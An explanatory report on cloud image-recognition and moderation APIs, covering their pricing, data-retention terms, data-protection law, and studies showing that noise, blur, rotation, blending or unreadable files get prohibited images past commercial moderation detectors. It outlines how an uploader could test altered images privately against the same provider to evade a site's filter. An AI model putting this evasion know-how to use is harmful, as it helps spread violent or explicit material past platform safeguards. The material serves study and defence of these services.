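# Security risks of cloud vision APIs for image classification and content moderation

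## How cloud image-recognition services work and who might attack them

A cloud vision API (application programming interface) lets a program send an image over the web to a company's image-recognition model and get back labels or scores. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba sell access to such models, mostly for about a dollar per thousand images. Some businesses use them to tag pictures so that shoppers can search a catalogue. Others use them to screen images the public uploads. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists online marketplaces, games companies and messaging platforms among the typical users of its moderation service.

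A business that uses a cloud image-recognition service needs neither training data nor machine-learning staff of its own. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as machine learning as a service, in which customers typically pay by the query. The provider runs the model, the customer is the business that pays to use it, and the uploader is the person whose picture the customer sends. Most of the security problems arise either because the customer sends pictures to an outside company and acts on the answers of a model it cannot inspect, or because the provider lets anyone with a payment card query a model that it spent a good deal to build.

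### One photo, from phone to decision

Suppose someone photographs a firework display and posts the picture to a local events site. The site is the provider's customer. Its server holds the picture back from publication and sends a copy to the provider. The uploader does not deal with the provider and probably does not know which one the site uses.

The server first has to show that it belongs to a paying account. In the procedure from Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, it sends a bearer token, a string that works for whoever presents it, and names the project to bill. Alibaba Cloud asks for an AccessKey pair, an identifier with a matching secret. Microsoft recommends its identity service, Entra ID, or a "managed identity", where the cloud platform supplies the credential so developers don't need to store one.

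The server sends requests to Google as JSON, a text format, so it first converts the image to text with an encoding called base64, which makes the file about 37% larger. Google Cloud accepts images of up to 20 MB but JSON requests of only up to 10 MB, so an image much over 7 MB doesn't fit in a request. The server must instead put the image in cloud storage or at a public web address and send its location. Alibaba's service can also fetch an image from a web address, but the address must be public and the download times out after three seconds.

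Sites have to change some photos before a cloud service will accept them. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, takes moderation images of up to 4 MB, between 50 and 7,200 pixels a side, and Microsoft does not list HEIC, the format in which iPhones normally save photos, among its supported formats. (Alibaba's service takes HEIC, and files of up to 20 MB.) A site that uses Azure will therefore often shrink or convert a phone photo first, so the copy Azure checks may differ from the one the site publishes.

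The provider's software decodes the compressed file into a grid of pixels, and it may not read the whole file. Alibaba Cloud, for example, takes only the first frame of an animated GIF and only the last picture in an ICO file, an icon format that can hold several. The software then usually scales the grid up or down, because many image networks accept only one size of input, and this can remove fine detail.

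The model turns the pixels into scores. Alibaba's sample response, which fits the firework photo, contains two labels. The label `violent_explosion`, described as "Fireworks content", has a confidence score of 92.40 out of 100 and a risk level of "high", while `violent_burning` has a score of 67.15 and a level of "medium". The whole image gets the higher of the two levels. Customers can adjust the score thresholds that separate "medium" from "high" for each label.

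The customer decides what happens next. Alibaba Cloud advises blocking "high" images at once, sending "medium" ones to a person, and treating "low" ones as harmless unless the business badly needs to catch every violation. A site that followed this advice with the settings in the sample would take down a photo of fireworks. The site could avoid this by switching off the label or raising the threshold, but it would then miss some pictures of real explosions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers include a setting in the request to send pictures to human reviewers.

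The service may also return no verdict. Alibaba has separate error codes for an image it could not download, a file that is too large, an unsupported format and a customer that has sent too many requests. The customer's own program has to decide what to do with the image in each case. If it publishes every image the service doesn't flag, an uploader can get past the filter with a file the service fails to read, without having to fool the model.

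### Four kinds of service

The oldest and simplest product is pre-trained labelling, which identifies what a picture contains, such as a dog, a landmark or a company logo. Google sells it as label detection, Amazon as part of Rekognition, and Microsoft as Azure Vision. The provider chooses the labels and trains a single model that all its customers use.

A moderation detector reports only whether an image belongs to a prohibited or sensitive category. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, expected detectors to be harder to attack than plain classifiers because a detector may locate objects or separate a figure from its background before a classifier labels the result, and may involve human judgement in complicated cases.

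The categories vary considerably between providers. Azure's detector has four: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft tells customers they cannot use it to detect illegal child exploitation images. Alibaba Cloud lists a label for such images, along with dozens of others that cover tattoos, food waste, maps of China and disgraced officials. When a business changes provider, what counts as a violation therefore changes to some degree.

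Customers with particular needs can train a model on their own pictures. Under AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, a custom labelling model costs $1 per hour of training and $4 per hour of running, even when it receives no images. A cheaper option is an adapter, an add-on that adjusts Amazon's standard moderation detector and can be trained with as few as 20 annotated images. Microsoft offers a comparable feature, in preview, for images and text that fit a newly emerging pattern of harm. Alibaba's customers can also keep a library of forbidden and exempted pictures. The service compares each upload with the library and returns a similarity score.

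The newest moderators are general-purpose multimodal models, which take images and text together and answer in text. Because these models accept written instructions, a customer can in principle describe its policy in words without training a model. Alibaba Cloud combines a specially trained version of its large model, Qwen, with smaller expert models in one moderation service. It also sells Qwen vision-language models as custom image moderators for 15 or 45 yuan per 10,000 images, according to its *Pricing for detection Agent*.

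### How the answers differ

Google's SafeSearch rates images in five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy), using words that range from VERY_UNLIKELY through POSSIBLE to VERY_LIKELY. According to Google Cloud (2016), a neural network computes a score between 0 and 1 for each category, but the customer receives only the word. Google Cloud suggested that a business might check by hand only the images rated POSSIBLE or above. In its example, a photo of avocado toast was rated VERY_UNLIKELY to be adult or violent but only UNLIKELY to be medical, apparently because it was a close-up.

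Amazon returns labels in a three-level hierarchy, giving each label's level, parent label and confidence score from 0 to 100. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Improving Content Moderation with Amazon Rekognition Bulk Analysis and Custom Moderation* (2024) includes an example in which one picture was labelled "Violence" at the top level, "Graphic Violence" below it and "Explosions and Blasts" at the bottom, all at 92.6%. The picture also scored 93.9% for being an illustration. A customer could use the illustration score to block photographs of explosions but allow cartoons of them. Unless the customer sets a different cut-off, Amazon omits labels that score below 50, so a picture whose highest score is 49 and one whose highest score is 2 both return no labels.

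Microsoft's Azure grades images 0, 2, 4 or 6 in each category according to how severe the consequences of showing the image would be, not how confident the model is, so a customer cannot carry a threshold over from Amazon by rescaling it. Alibaba returns a confidence score to two decimal places for every label and a risk level derived from that score.

### Prices and rate limits

The table gives list prices in US dollars and default limits, most of which customers can ask the provider to raise. Google's prices are from Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision 价格* as of September 2025, and Alibaba's are from Alibaba Cloud's *Image Moderation Enhanced Edition 2.0*, updated in March 2026. Azure's price is from *AI Content Safety*, a guide to Azure costs by the software vendor Turbo360, and its rate limit is as of December 2025. Amazon's limits, from AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas*, vary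 by operation and by the region that receives the request.

| Service | Price per 1,000 images | Default rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud: labels or SafeSearch | $1.50; less above 5 million a month | 1,800 requests a minute |
| AWS: Rekognition labels or moderation | $1.00; less above 1 million a month | 5 to 100 requests a second for most image operations |
| Microsoft: Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane | $0.75, from Turbo360 | 1,000 requests per 10 seconds |
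| Alibaba Cloud: baseline check | $0.60 | 100 requests a second |
| Alibaba Cloud: large and small models combined | $1.20 | 50 requests a second |

Small users pay little or nothing. Google gives away the first 1,000 units of each feature every month, and SafeSearch costs nothing extra for customers who already pay for labels on the same images. Microsoft allows 5,000 free images a month. New AWS customers get up to $200 in credits, but AWS closed its bulk image analysis to them from April 30, 2026, according to *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*. Azure's labelling service has tighter rate limits than its moderation service. Microsoft's *Azure Vision API Frequently Asked Questions*, from the documentation for the version of Azure that operates in China, lists the labelling limits as 20 requests a minute on the free tier and 20 a second on the paid tier.

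These figures also determine an attacker's query budget, the number of requests the attacker can afford or is allowed to send. Li and colleagues noted that the best attacks on cloud classifiers before 2019 needed hundreds of thousands of queries. At Amazon's current price, 300,000 queries cost $300, and at Google's default limit they take under three hours, even with one image per request. Both companies still charge the prices that Li and colleagues listed. Price and default limits may therefore stop a casual attacker, but they won't stop someone with a commercial reason to persist.

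### Why an altered picture can fool a model

Nearly all of these products use a neural network, which is a function *F* that takes a list of numbers *X* and produces another list, *Y* = *F*(*X*). For a colour picture 200 pixels square, *X* holds 120,000 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. In a plain classifier with *m* possible labels, *Y* holds *m* probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier picks the label with the largest probability. The function contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program adjusts them until the outputs mostly agree with labels that people have given to a large collection of pictures.

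Moderation services often score each category separately, so the scores need not add up to a fixed total. For example, a picture may be both violent and sexual. The result then depends on whether each score passes its own threshold.

Training makes the function behave well on pictures like those in the collection, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so on every possible list of 120,000 numbers. An attacker can exploit this by adding a perturbation δ to a picture *X* to create an adversarial example, *X*\* = *X* + δ, which a person would judge the same way as *X* but the model labels differently.

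A change too faint to see can lower the score substantially because many small effects add up. Let *g*ᵢ be how strongly the score responds to the *i*-th number in the picture. Changing that number by a small amount δᵢ moves the score by about *g*ᵢδᵢ. If the attacker shifts every number by the same tiny amount ε, each in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by roughly ε(|*g*₁| + |*g*₂| + … + |*g*ₙ|). With 120,000 terms in the sum, the fall can be large even though no single pixel changes noticeably.

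Getting an image past a filter is easier than this suggests, because any wrong but harmless label will do. The attacker can also change the image visibly. Li and colleagues point out that people still recognise a politician in a picture after an attacker has altered many of its pixels, so the damaged image can still carry its message.

An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute the values *g*ᵢ directly. An ordinary user of a cloud vision API has only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs but not see the model's internals, including its parameters. An attacker with this access has two main options. They can send many slightly different versions of a picture and infer from the outputs which changes help. Or they can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they control, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also misleads the hidden model.

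An attacker who relies on repeated queries learns more from numeric scores than from answers in words. If a score drops from 92.40 to 92.10, the attacker learns that the last change helped, whereas a service that answers only in words would return VERY_LIKELY both times. Li and colleagues add that full probabilities reveal more than separate scores, because the probabilities of different labels depend on one another.

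### Who might attack whom

An uploader may try to deceive the customer's filter, which would harm the customer and the people who see the picture. On the site, the uploader learns only whether a picture appears, and may lose their account after repeated failures. But anyone who guesses the right provider can open an account there, test versions of the picture privately on the same model, and upload only the one that worked. Li and colleagues assume roughly this kind of attacker, an API client with a limited number of queries. Private tests don't reveal the customer's thresholds or any resizing or conversion its server performs first, so a careful attacker will aim for a score well below any likely threshold.

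The provider, by contrast, worries that a paying user will copy its model. In the usual attack, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, the user sends a set of images, records the answers, trains a substitute on the resulting pairs, and then chooses new images that should reveal the most about what the substitute still gets wrong. Researchers measure success partly by fidelity, the share of test images on which the copy and the original agree. A million answers from Amazon would cost about $1,000, a modest sum if the copy comes close to a model that took years to build, but only experiments can show how close a copy of a commercial vision service can come. A good copy would also serve as a surrogate, which would help uploaders attack the service.

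A third risk is that the provider or an intruder could expose customers' images, which in a moderation service include the ones people would least want strangers to see. Copies of one photo can remain on the customer's server, in cloud storage, at a public web address if the customer submitted it that way, and on the provider's machines. Alibaba Cloud deletes directly uploaded files after 30 minutes. It runs its large model only in Singapore, so images submitted through its Frankfurt or Virginia service are sent there for analysis, although the data and logs stay in the original region. How long providers keep images, and whether they train on them, depends on their terms.

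Finally, a thief may use the customer's credentials. A bearer token or an AccessKey pair identifies an account rather than a person, so anyone who finds one in published code can act with that account's powers. At Alibaba's default limit of 50 calls a second, a thief could run up charges of more than $5,000 a day on the large-model service. If the stolen login also opens the management console, the thief could switch off detection categories or add pictures to the library of exempted images, and the filter would then let those images through without any adversarial example. Even a thief who only wants free image recognition can disrupt the customer's service. Google Cloud applies its request limit to the whole project, across every application and IP address that uses it, so the thief's traffic can use up the allowance and cause the customer's own server to receive errors instead of results.

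## What providers say they do with customers' images

Google, AWS, Microsoft and Alibaba differ considerably in how long they may keep a customer's image and what else they may do with it. AWS's own documents are not fully consistent on these points.

The table covers the simplest case, in which the customer sends one image and immediately gets labels or a verdict back. Its entries come from Google Cloud's *Data Usage FAQ* (updated August 2026), AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* (as of July 2026) and service terms (published May 2026), Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety* (as of July 2025), and Alibaba Cloud's *Product features* and *Security Compliance FAQs*. Alibaba now calls its moderation service AI Guardrails.

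| Question | Google Cloud Vision | Amazon Rekognition | Azure AI Content Safety | Alibaba AI Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the provider keep the image? | No, it processes the image in memory | It may, with no stated time limit | No | Yes, for seven days |
| May it train models on the image? | No | Yes, unless the customer opts out | No | Not without the customer's consent |
| Where does the image go? | Not stated in the FAQ | The chosen region, but copies kept for improvement may go elsewhere | The chosen region only | The chosen region, or Singapore for the large model |
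| May staff see it? | Not stated in the FAQ | Authorised employees only | No | Not without the customer's consent |
| What can the customer change? | Whether to use batch jobs, which write to disk | Whether AWS uses images for improvement | The region | The region, and whether to save evidence |

In *Data and privacy for Image Analysis*, as of May 2024, Microsoft promises that Azure's labelling service will process each image in the region where the customer set up the service and will keep neither the image nor the results.

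Alibaba's seven-day period seems to conflict with the 30-minute limit it gives for directly uploaded files in the enhanced edition of image moderation. The 30 minutes may apply only to the temporary upload and the seven days to the record that the customer can look up afterwards, or the two figures may belong to different versions of the service. A customer who needs the shorter period should ask Alibaba to confirm it in writing.

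Google, Microsoft and Alibaba don't name any subprocessors (outside companies that handle customers' data for a provider) in these documents. Google promises not to share images with any third party, and Microsoft says it hosts the Content Safety models on its own infrastructure. Cloud companies generally list their subprocessors separately, alongside their data-processing agreements.

### Google and AWS on training

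Google says it uses submitted images only to provide the service and does not train its Vision features on them. An August 2025 copy of Google Cloud's *Data Usage FAQ* has the same wording on how Google uses and shares images, so the promise has been stable for at least a year.

AWS, by contrast, lists Rekognition in its service terms among the AI services whose content it may store and use by default. It may use any image that Rekognition processes to improve Rekognition and its underlying technology. It may also use images that are not personal data to improve other AI products of AWS and its sister companies. For either purpose, it may store the images outside the region the customer chose.

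AWS uses "improvement" broadly. Its *AI services opt-out policies* lists fixing operational problems, evaluating performance, debugging and training models as examples. The Rekognition FAQ is even broader than the terms, because AWS mentions improving its other AI technologies there without excluding personal data. Under the terms alone, AWS could use a photo of a recognisable person to help train Rekognition but not an unrelated Amazon product. AWS does not explain in that clause how it distinguishes images that contain personal data from those that do not.

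The default appears to be current. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, recorded a version of AWS's terms dated June 9 that still names Rekognition. Its page *Customer may opt out of AI Service Content usage* quotes the opt-out sentence from a copy captured on October 2. ConductAtlas had not yet checked that sentence against AWS's next version, dated October 13.

AWS's *Understanding non-storage and storage API operations* lists label detection among Rekognition's "non-storage" operations, for which it says the service stores no information. Yet AWS's security guidance for industries says that AWS may store images sent to Rekognition and use them to improve the service, so a developer who reads only the technical guide could easily be misled. The guide's distinction is probably between operations that save facial data for later searches and operations that don't.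 A cautious customer should go by the service terms, because they are part of the contract.

AWS's statements about staff access are also hard to reconcile. The Rekognition FAQ says only authorised employees have access. AWS's page about privacy features says the company prohibits remote access by its staff unless the customer asks for it, the law requires it, or AWS needs it to prevent fraud and abuse. Those exceptions don't include service improvement, yet the same page lists Rekognition among the services that may transfer data for that purpose. The prohibition may cover only data in the customer's account and not the copies set aside for improvement, but AWS doesn't say so.

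### What the AWS opt-out deletes and leaves

The opt-out works through AWS Organizations, a tool for managing several AWS accounts together. According to AWS (2025), an administrator signs in to the organisation's management account and presses a button, or attaches a ready-made policy from the command line. The policy covers every supported AI service, including ones AWS adds later, and the other accounts in the organisation cannot change it. A customer can also opt out of individual services. AWS is introducing a simpler route through its account settings, but only a limited number of customers can use it so far (AWS, *Opt out of use of your content for service improvement*).

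When a customer opts out, AWS also deletes the image copies that the service had already stored for improvement, so a business that discovers the default after two years can still have its old images removed. A customer who doesn't opt out can ask AWS Support to delete stored images, though AWS warns that this may make the service work less well for them.

AWS keeps whatever it needs to provide the service, such as a searchable collection of faces that the customer has built. It promises to delete stored copies of images, but it doesn't promise to retrain any model already trained on them.

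The difference between opting out of service improvement and opting out of storage was unclear when AWS introduced the policy. Tech Monitor reported that AWS's page at first told customers that opting out would ensure their data "is not persisted within AWS AI service data stores". AWS later narrowed the statement to content stored or used for service improvements.

### Batch jobs, saved pictures and metadata

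Google's promise to keep images off disk applies only to immediate requests. In a batch job, the customer submits many images and collects the results later, so Google has to store the images in the meantime. It typically deletes them as soon as it finishes processing them, and automatically deletes any that remain after a few hours. A customer who cannot accept even brief storage can send the images as immediate requests instead.

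AWS tells customers who cannot use its bulk tool to send ordinary image requests for pictures they store in S3. The originals then stay in the customer's S3 storage until the customer deletes them, regardless of what Rekognition does with its copies.

Customers also create lasting copies of images when they use some optional features. A business that trains its own model must provide training pictures, which AWS encrypts on disk. Since 2021, customers have been able to supply their own encryption key, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels adds support for KMS encryption* (2021). The key helps protect the pictures from someone who obtains the stored files, but the service must still decrypt them for training.

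Alibaba's features can create copies of images that a customer might not expect. Alibaba Cloud says that when a customer's staff review flagged images in its console, the service can automatically add those images to a sample library. The customer can also have the service save evidence to the customer's own cloud storage, including images that passed the check. For images on a local machine, Alibaba "strongly" recommends uploading them to cloud storage and submitting a publicly accessible link. Anyone who obtains the link while it works can open the image, even if Alibaba has already deleted its own copy.

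Providers treat information about a request less strictly than the image itself. Google temporarily logs details such as the time and size of each request to improve the service and combat abuse. AWS may use data about how customers use its services to improve them, and its opt-out for AI content does not mention this data. AWS also excludes labels, resource names and access rules from its definition of customer content, and warns that text in these fields may end up in billing or diagnostic logs. If a site puts an uploader's email address in a storage folder's name, the address therefore does not get the protection that covers the photo.

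### Multimodal models and abuse monitoring

The promises in the table apply to specialised vision services. A business that uses a general multimodal model to moderate its images gets different terms, even from the same provider, because the provider also monitors for misuse of the model.

Microsoft says it doesn't use customers' prompts or images to train its general models without permission, and that OpenAI cannot see them. But if Microsoft's systems detect signs of abuse, they may select a sample of a customer's inputs and outputs for review. Other AI models normally do this review, and Microsoft doesn't store the material for it. Microsoft's employees carry out further reviews "as necessary", and Microsoft keeps the material for these. The employees must use secure workstations and get a manager's approval for access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are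 located there.

Abuse monitoring matters more for moderation than for most uses, because a site that sends a model every picture its users have flagged is sending a steady stream of violence and nudity, roughly what the monitoring is designed to detect. Larger customers with a Microsoft account team can apply to switch off the storage and human review, but automated review may continue. If it detects severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask them to accept human review again.

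The region where images are processed can also change. Azure customers can choose a "Global" deployment, which lets Microsoft process prompts wherever it runs the model, although stored data stays in the customer's chosen geography. Batch jobs always work this way. A European business that switches from using Content Safety within one region to running batch jobs on a general-purpose model could therefore have its images processed outside Europe.

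In April 2026, AWS stated that Bedrock, its service for renting out general models, did not store inputs or outputs. Versions of the terms archived by ConductAtlas show that by June 1 AWS was allowed to store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. On June 9, AWS limited this storage to certain models but added that it may review the material if it detects a potential violation. To use some Anthropic models, customers must now also let AWS transfer content to Anthropic for abuse detection.

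On Amazon Bedrock, the retention rules depend on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists most OpenAI models, except several openly available ones, among those for which AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days. AWS's *Data retention* warns that even if a customer turns off the ordinary storage option, data sent to some models may still be kept for safety review. To guarantee that no data is kept, a customer must set the retention mode to "none". Some models are then unavailable because their makers require AWS to carry out human review.

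### What a customer can check

If a provider breaks a promise in its contract, the customer can sue, and regulators may also act. But the customer has to find out first, and the labels returned for the firework photo look the same whether the provider discards the photo or keeps it for years.

An AWS customer can look up which opt-out policy applies to each of its accounts. A Microsoft customer with permission to turn off abuse-monitoring storage can check that a property called "ContentLogging" is set to "false". These checks confirm that the provider has recorded the customer's choice, but they do not show what happens to a particular image.

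Activity logs have similar limits. AWS customers can record actions on their accounts with a tool called CloudTrail. The Rekognition FAQ lists the actions that CloudTrail records, such as creating or deleting a collection of faces, but the list doesn't include requests to analyse images. A log of the customer's own actions also wouldn't show an AWS engineer opening a stored copy of an image.

Outside auditors can see more than customers can. Alibaba has signed up to the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, a set of data-protection commitments for cloud companies. *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (EU Cloud CoC, 2025) lists Content Moderation among the services covered, and a further verification followed in June 2026 (EU Cloud CoC, 2026). These verifications are better evidence than a company's statement about itself, but they cover its general procedures and can't confirm how every image was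 handled. Most customers have little other evidence unless there is a leak or the provider uses hardware that can prove which software handled an image.

A customer should also save a dated copy of the terms it relied on, because a provider's assurances can lapse quickly, as happened with Bedrock this spring.

### What data-protection law asks of the customer

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a business that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. A photo of a recognisable person is personal data. The events site is therefore normally the controller for the pictures it receives, and the cloud company is its processor, but the site remains responsible for the pictures.

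The site needs a lawful reason to screen the pictures, such as a legitimate interest in keeping illegal material off its pages, and it must tell people that it sends their pictures to an outside company. It also needs a contract that requires the provider to follow the site's instructions, protect the data, and delete or return it when the service ends. AWS automatically includes such an agreement in its service terms, along with the European Commission's standard clauses for transfers to countries without equivalent protection. The site must also authorise any subprocessors, and if its authorisation is only general, the provider must give it the chance to object to new ones.

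The AWS training clause complicates this arrangement. Under the GDPR, a processor that starts to decide for itself what to do with the data counts as a controller for that use. But under the AWS clause, customers "agree and instruct" AWS to use their images to improve its products. On that wording, the customer has requested the training and must justify it to the people in the pictures. A site can easily explain why it checks uploads for violence, but it would have more difficulty explaining why a stranger's photo should be used to improve Amazon's products. Customers who opt out of training don't have to justify that use.

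AWS also makes the customer responsible for notifying users and getting any consent the law requires from people in the pictures, including parental consent under children's privacy law. The site has no practical way to ask everyone in a crowd watching fireworks. The GDPR doesn't always require consent, so the site can often rely on another legal basis, but it must work out which one beforehand.

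If someone in the crowd asks the site to erase the photo and has a right to this, the site must also deal with the provider's copies. Google should have no copy left if the site used immediate requests. Alibaba's copy should be gone within a week, unless the site saved the picture as evidence or added it to a library. An AWS customer who hasn't opted out would have to contact AWS Support, and under the terms the customer must tell AWS when the law requires deletion.

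The GDPR requires special justification when a business uses biometric data to identify people. A portrait counts as biometric data only when software processes it in a way that allows or confirms the identification of a particular person, such as by matching it against a collection of known faces. Checking a portrait for nudity doesn't make it biometric data.

To match faces, Rekognition turns each one into a face vector, a list of numbers that represents its features. AWS promises to store and search these vectors only at the customer's direction or when it must to run the service or obey the law, and not to use them for anything else without written instructions. The original images still fall under the general improvement clause, so customers who use face search are subject to two sets of terms. AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* add conditions where laws such as the Illinois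 Biometric Information Privacy Act apply. AWS offers sample wording for the notice but leaves customers to decide whether it is legally sufficient.

Images of child sexual abuse are harder still to handle, because simply possessing them is a crime in many countries. AWS warns that Rekognition's moderation feature does not detect whether an image contains such material. It also makes Bedrock customers responsible for ensuring that they and their users upload no illegal images. This condition is awkward for customers who use the model for moderation, because they send it images that nobody has checked yet.

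Bedrock may compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Amazon says it rejects and reports any matches, and under the June 2026 terms AWS may review a flagged picture before reporting it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The provider's report does not necessarily fulfil the site's own duties. US law requires online platforms to report apparent abuse material that they become aware of and to preserve what they report, so a site cannot always delete such a picture at once. The site also should not let an automatic evidence feature copy the picture into ordinary storage, where any employee with access to the folder could open it.

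## Tests of ordinary image changes on live services

An uploader can try to mislead an image-recognition service with changes that any photo editor can make, such as adding noise, blurring, rotating or altering colours. People can usually see these changes, and the attacker does not need a surrogate model or any knowledge of the model under attack. Researchers have tested such changes on commercial services since at least 2017.

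### Noise and Google's labels

In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017), Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran added impulse noise to 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and submitted them to the demonstration page of Google's service. Impulse noise replaces a random share of a picture's pixel values with 0 or 255, the darkest and brightest values. The researchers started with a little noise in each photograph and increased it in steps until none of the returned labels fitted the original picture.

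Google's service mislabelled pictures at an average of 14.25% noise, or about one pixel value in seven, and 35% was enough for every picture. Its top label for a noisy teapot was "Biology", and for a noisy aeroplane it was "Bird", although a person could easily recognise both. Face detection withstood more noise, failing at an average of 23.8% on 40 portraits. Gaussian noise, which shifts every value by a random amount, had similar effects.

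The researchers could see the labels and keep adding noise, so their result applies to an attacker with access to the same service, but not to an uploader who has to guess how much noise to add.

### Four providers and 100 cats

Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, extended the test to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, a smaller image-recognition company. Goodman and Wei worked for Baidu, a Chinese internet company whose competing service they did not include. They applied Gaussian noise, impulse noise, rotation and colour removal to 100 pictures of cats, and counted a change as successful when the service's top label was not "cat".

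The success rate reached 98% against Google and Clarifai and 100% against Microsoft, but only 54% against Amazon. Goodman and Wei suspect that Amazon cleans up images before its model processes them, though they have no direct evidence.

Microsoft's service put "cat" first for only 58 of the 100 unaltered pictures, while the other three did so for 97 to 99. Under the study's definition, the remaining 42 pictures would count as successful attacks even without any changes. The 100% success rate against Microsoft is still informative, because the changes must also have removed "cat" from first place for the 58 pictures the service had labelled correctly. But any lower rate for Microsoft mixes the effect of the attack with the service's ordinary mistakes. The definition is also strict for all four services, because it counts an attack as successful even if the service puts "mammal" first and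 "cat" second.

Goodman and Wei also blended each cat with an unrelated background full of fine detail. This worked on all four services, including Amazon's, 98% of the time. But in the most effective blends, the cat contributed only a small part of the final picture. Goodman and Wei say a person can still make out the cat, but they don't report testing this with viewers.

### Why noise and colour changes work

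Random noise moves a model's score much less than a computed perturbation of the same size. In a computed perturbation, every small change pushes the score the same way, so the shift grows with *n*, the number of values in the image. Random changes push the score up as often as down and mostly cancel out, so the typical shift grows only with √*n*. For an image with 120,000 values, the computed perturbation is about 350 times as effective. This estimate is rough because networks don't respond in proportion to large changes, but it explains why random noise generally has to be strong enough to see before it changes the result.

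Strong noise also disrupts the first layer of a typical image network, which detects edges by computing differences between neighbouring pixels. In a smooth patch with values of 120, 121 and 122, the differences are tiny. If noise turns the middle value into 255, they jump to 135 and 133, and the layer responds as it would to a sharp edge. Enough of these specks will hide a cat's outline among false edges. Goodman and Wei inspected the first layer of VGG19, a public network, and found that blending did similar damage, because the layer's output contained much of the background and little usable information about the cat.

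Blur removes fine detail. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Geirhos and colleagues that links sensitivity to blur with "texture bias", the tendency of image networks to rely on surface patterns. A person can recognise a blurred cat by its shape, but a network that has learned to depend on fur loses much of the information it uses. Similarly, if a detector has learned to associate nudity with skin colour, it may give a lower score to a picture without that colour.

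Newer models have some of the same weaknesses. *Edge Reliability Gap* also cites research by Bao and colleagues on CLIP, a widely used family of networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. As damage to the pictures increases, these lists become more alike, even for different kinds of object, which makes the objects harder for the software to tell apart. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes current models as sensitive to damage that often doesn't stop people from understanding a picture. But mild damage sometimes improves a model's accuracy, and the answers to many test questions hardly change.

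### Repairing the picture first

Hosseini and colleagues found that filtering noisy pictures before sending them to Google undid most of the noise's effect on the labels. For the original photo of a gazelle, the top two labels were "Mammal" at 92% and "Gazelle" at 91%. With noise, the top label was "Ecosystem" and none of the labels named an animal. Filtering restored the original top two labels and their scores.

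Filters work because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. A median filter replaces each pixel's value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If eight of nine pixels have a value of 120 and the ninth is a speck at 255, the median is 120 and the speck disappears. A plain average would leave a smudge at 135. Gaussian noise changes every pixel a little, and Goodman and Wei found that a weighted average removes it better.

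Goodman and Wei couldn't retrain the commercial models, so they tested defenses on their own network, which classified four kinds of animal. They added rotated and greyscale pictures to its training data and filtered noise from its inputs. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 95% on pictures with impulse noise, and from between 40% and 70% to 80% on the other three simple changes. On blended pictures, it rose only from 25%, the rate expected from guessing, to 40%. The extra training data lowered accuracy on clean pictures by one percentage point, though a service with thousands of labels might lose more.

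Noise filters do not correct rotation. In *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019) rotated 100 street photographs through 360 degrees in small steps and compared Google's labels with those for the upright originals. Slight rotations removed some of the high-confidence labels, and large rotations removed most of them. The team then trained a network on about 41,000 street images to estimate the angle and straighten each picture before it reached Google's service. This restored most of the labels.

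Apte and colleagues' scoring method somewhat exaggerates the problem because it gives no credit for a different label that is also true. When the top label for one building changed from "Landmark" to "Architecture", the new label received no credit. Their repair is still useful because a customer can straighten pictures on its own server without the provider's help.

### Five moderation services in 2019

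Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether ordinary image changes would get prohibited pictures past moderation detectors from AWS, Azure, Google, Alibaba and Baidu. They used 300 images in three categories: pornography, violence and politicians.

The tests began with unaltered images. Of 100 pornographic images, Baidu caught 95, Google 90, AWS 84, Alibaba 67 and Azure 54. Violence was much harder to detect, with Baidu catching only 32 images and Google 30.

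Li and colleagues attacked the services using only images that each service had already caught. This is a better design than the cat test, because an ordinary miss can't count as a successful attack. But the success rates therefore exclude the unaltered images that services missed, which may be the larger weakness. Azure missed 46 unaltered pornographic images, and Google and Baidu often missed unaltered violent ones. The results for attacks on violent images also rest on about 30 pictures for each of those two services, so a single picture changes the rate by more than three percentage points.

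Li and colleagues report that ordinary image processing succeeded about 100% of the time. That figure pools several visible distortions, which can raise the rate a great deal. If five distortions each got half the pictures through, independently of one another, at least one would work on 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, of the pictures. A pooled rate is reasonable for an attacker who has a private account with the provider and can try each distortion in turn, but it is much less useful for estimating the success of someone who picks one distortion and uploads the picture once.

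The study's other headline figure, a success rate of over 90%, is less reliable. Li and colleagues report it in their abstract for methods that use semantic segmentation, which separates the main subject from its background, to aim changes at the part of the picture that matters most. Some of these methods are closer to computed perturbations than to photo editing. Many of the rates in the results table are far lower, so the 90% isn't typical of the study, though it may describe the most favourable combinations of method and service.

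### Visible damage when no person looks

On many sites, human moderators see a picture only if software has flagged it, which is roughly the arrangement that Alibaba Cloud recommends. A speckled or grey picture would not fool a moderator, but if the distortion lowers the software's score far enough, the moderator will not see it.

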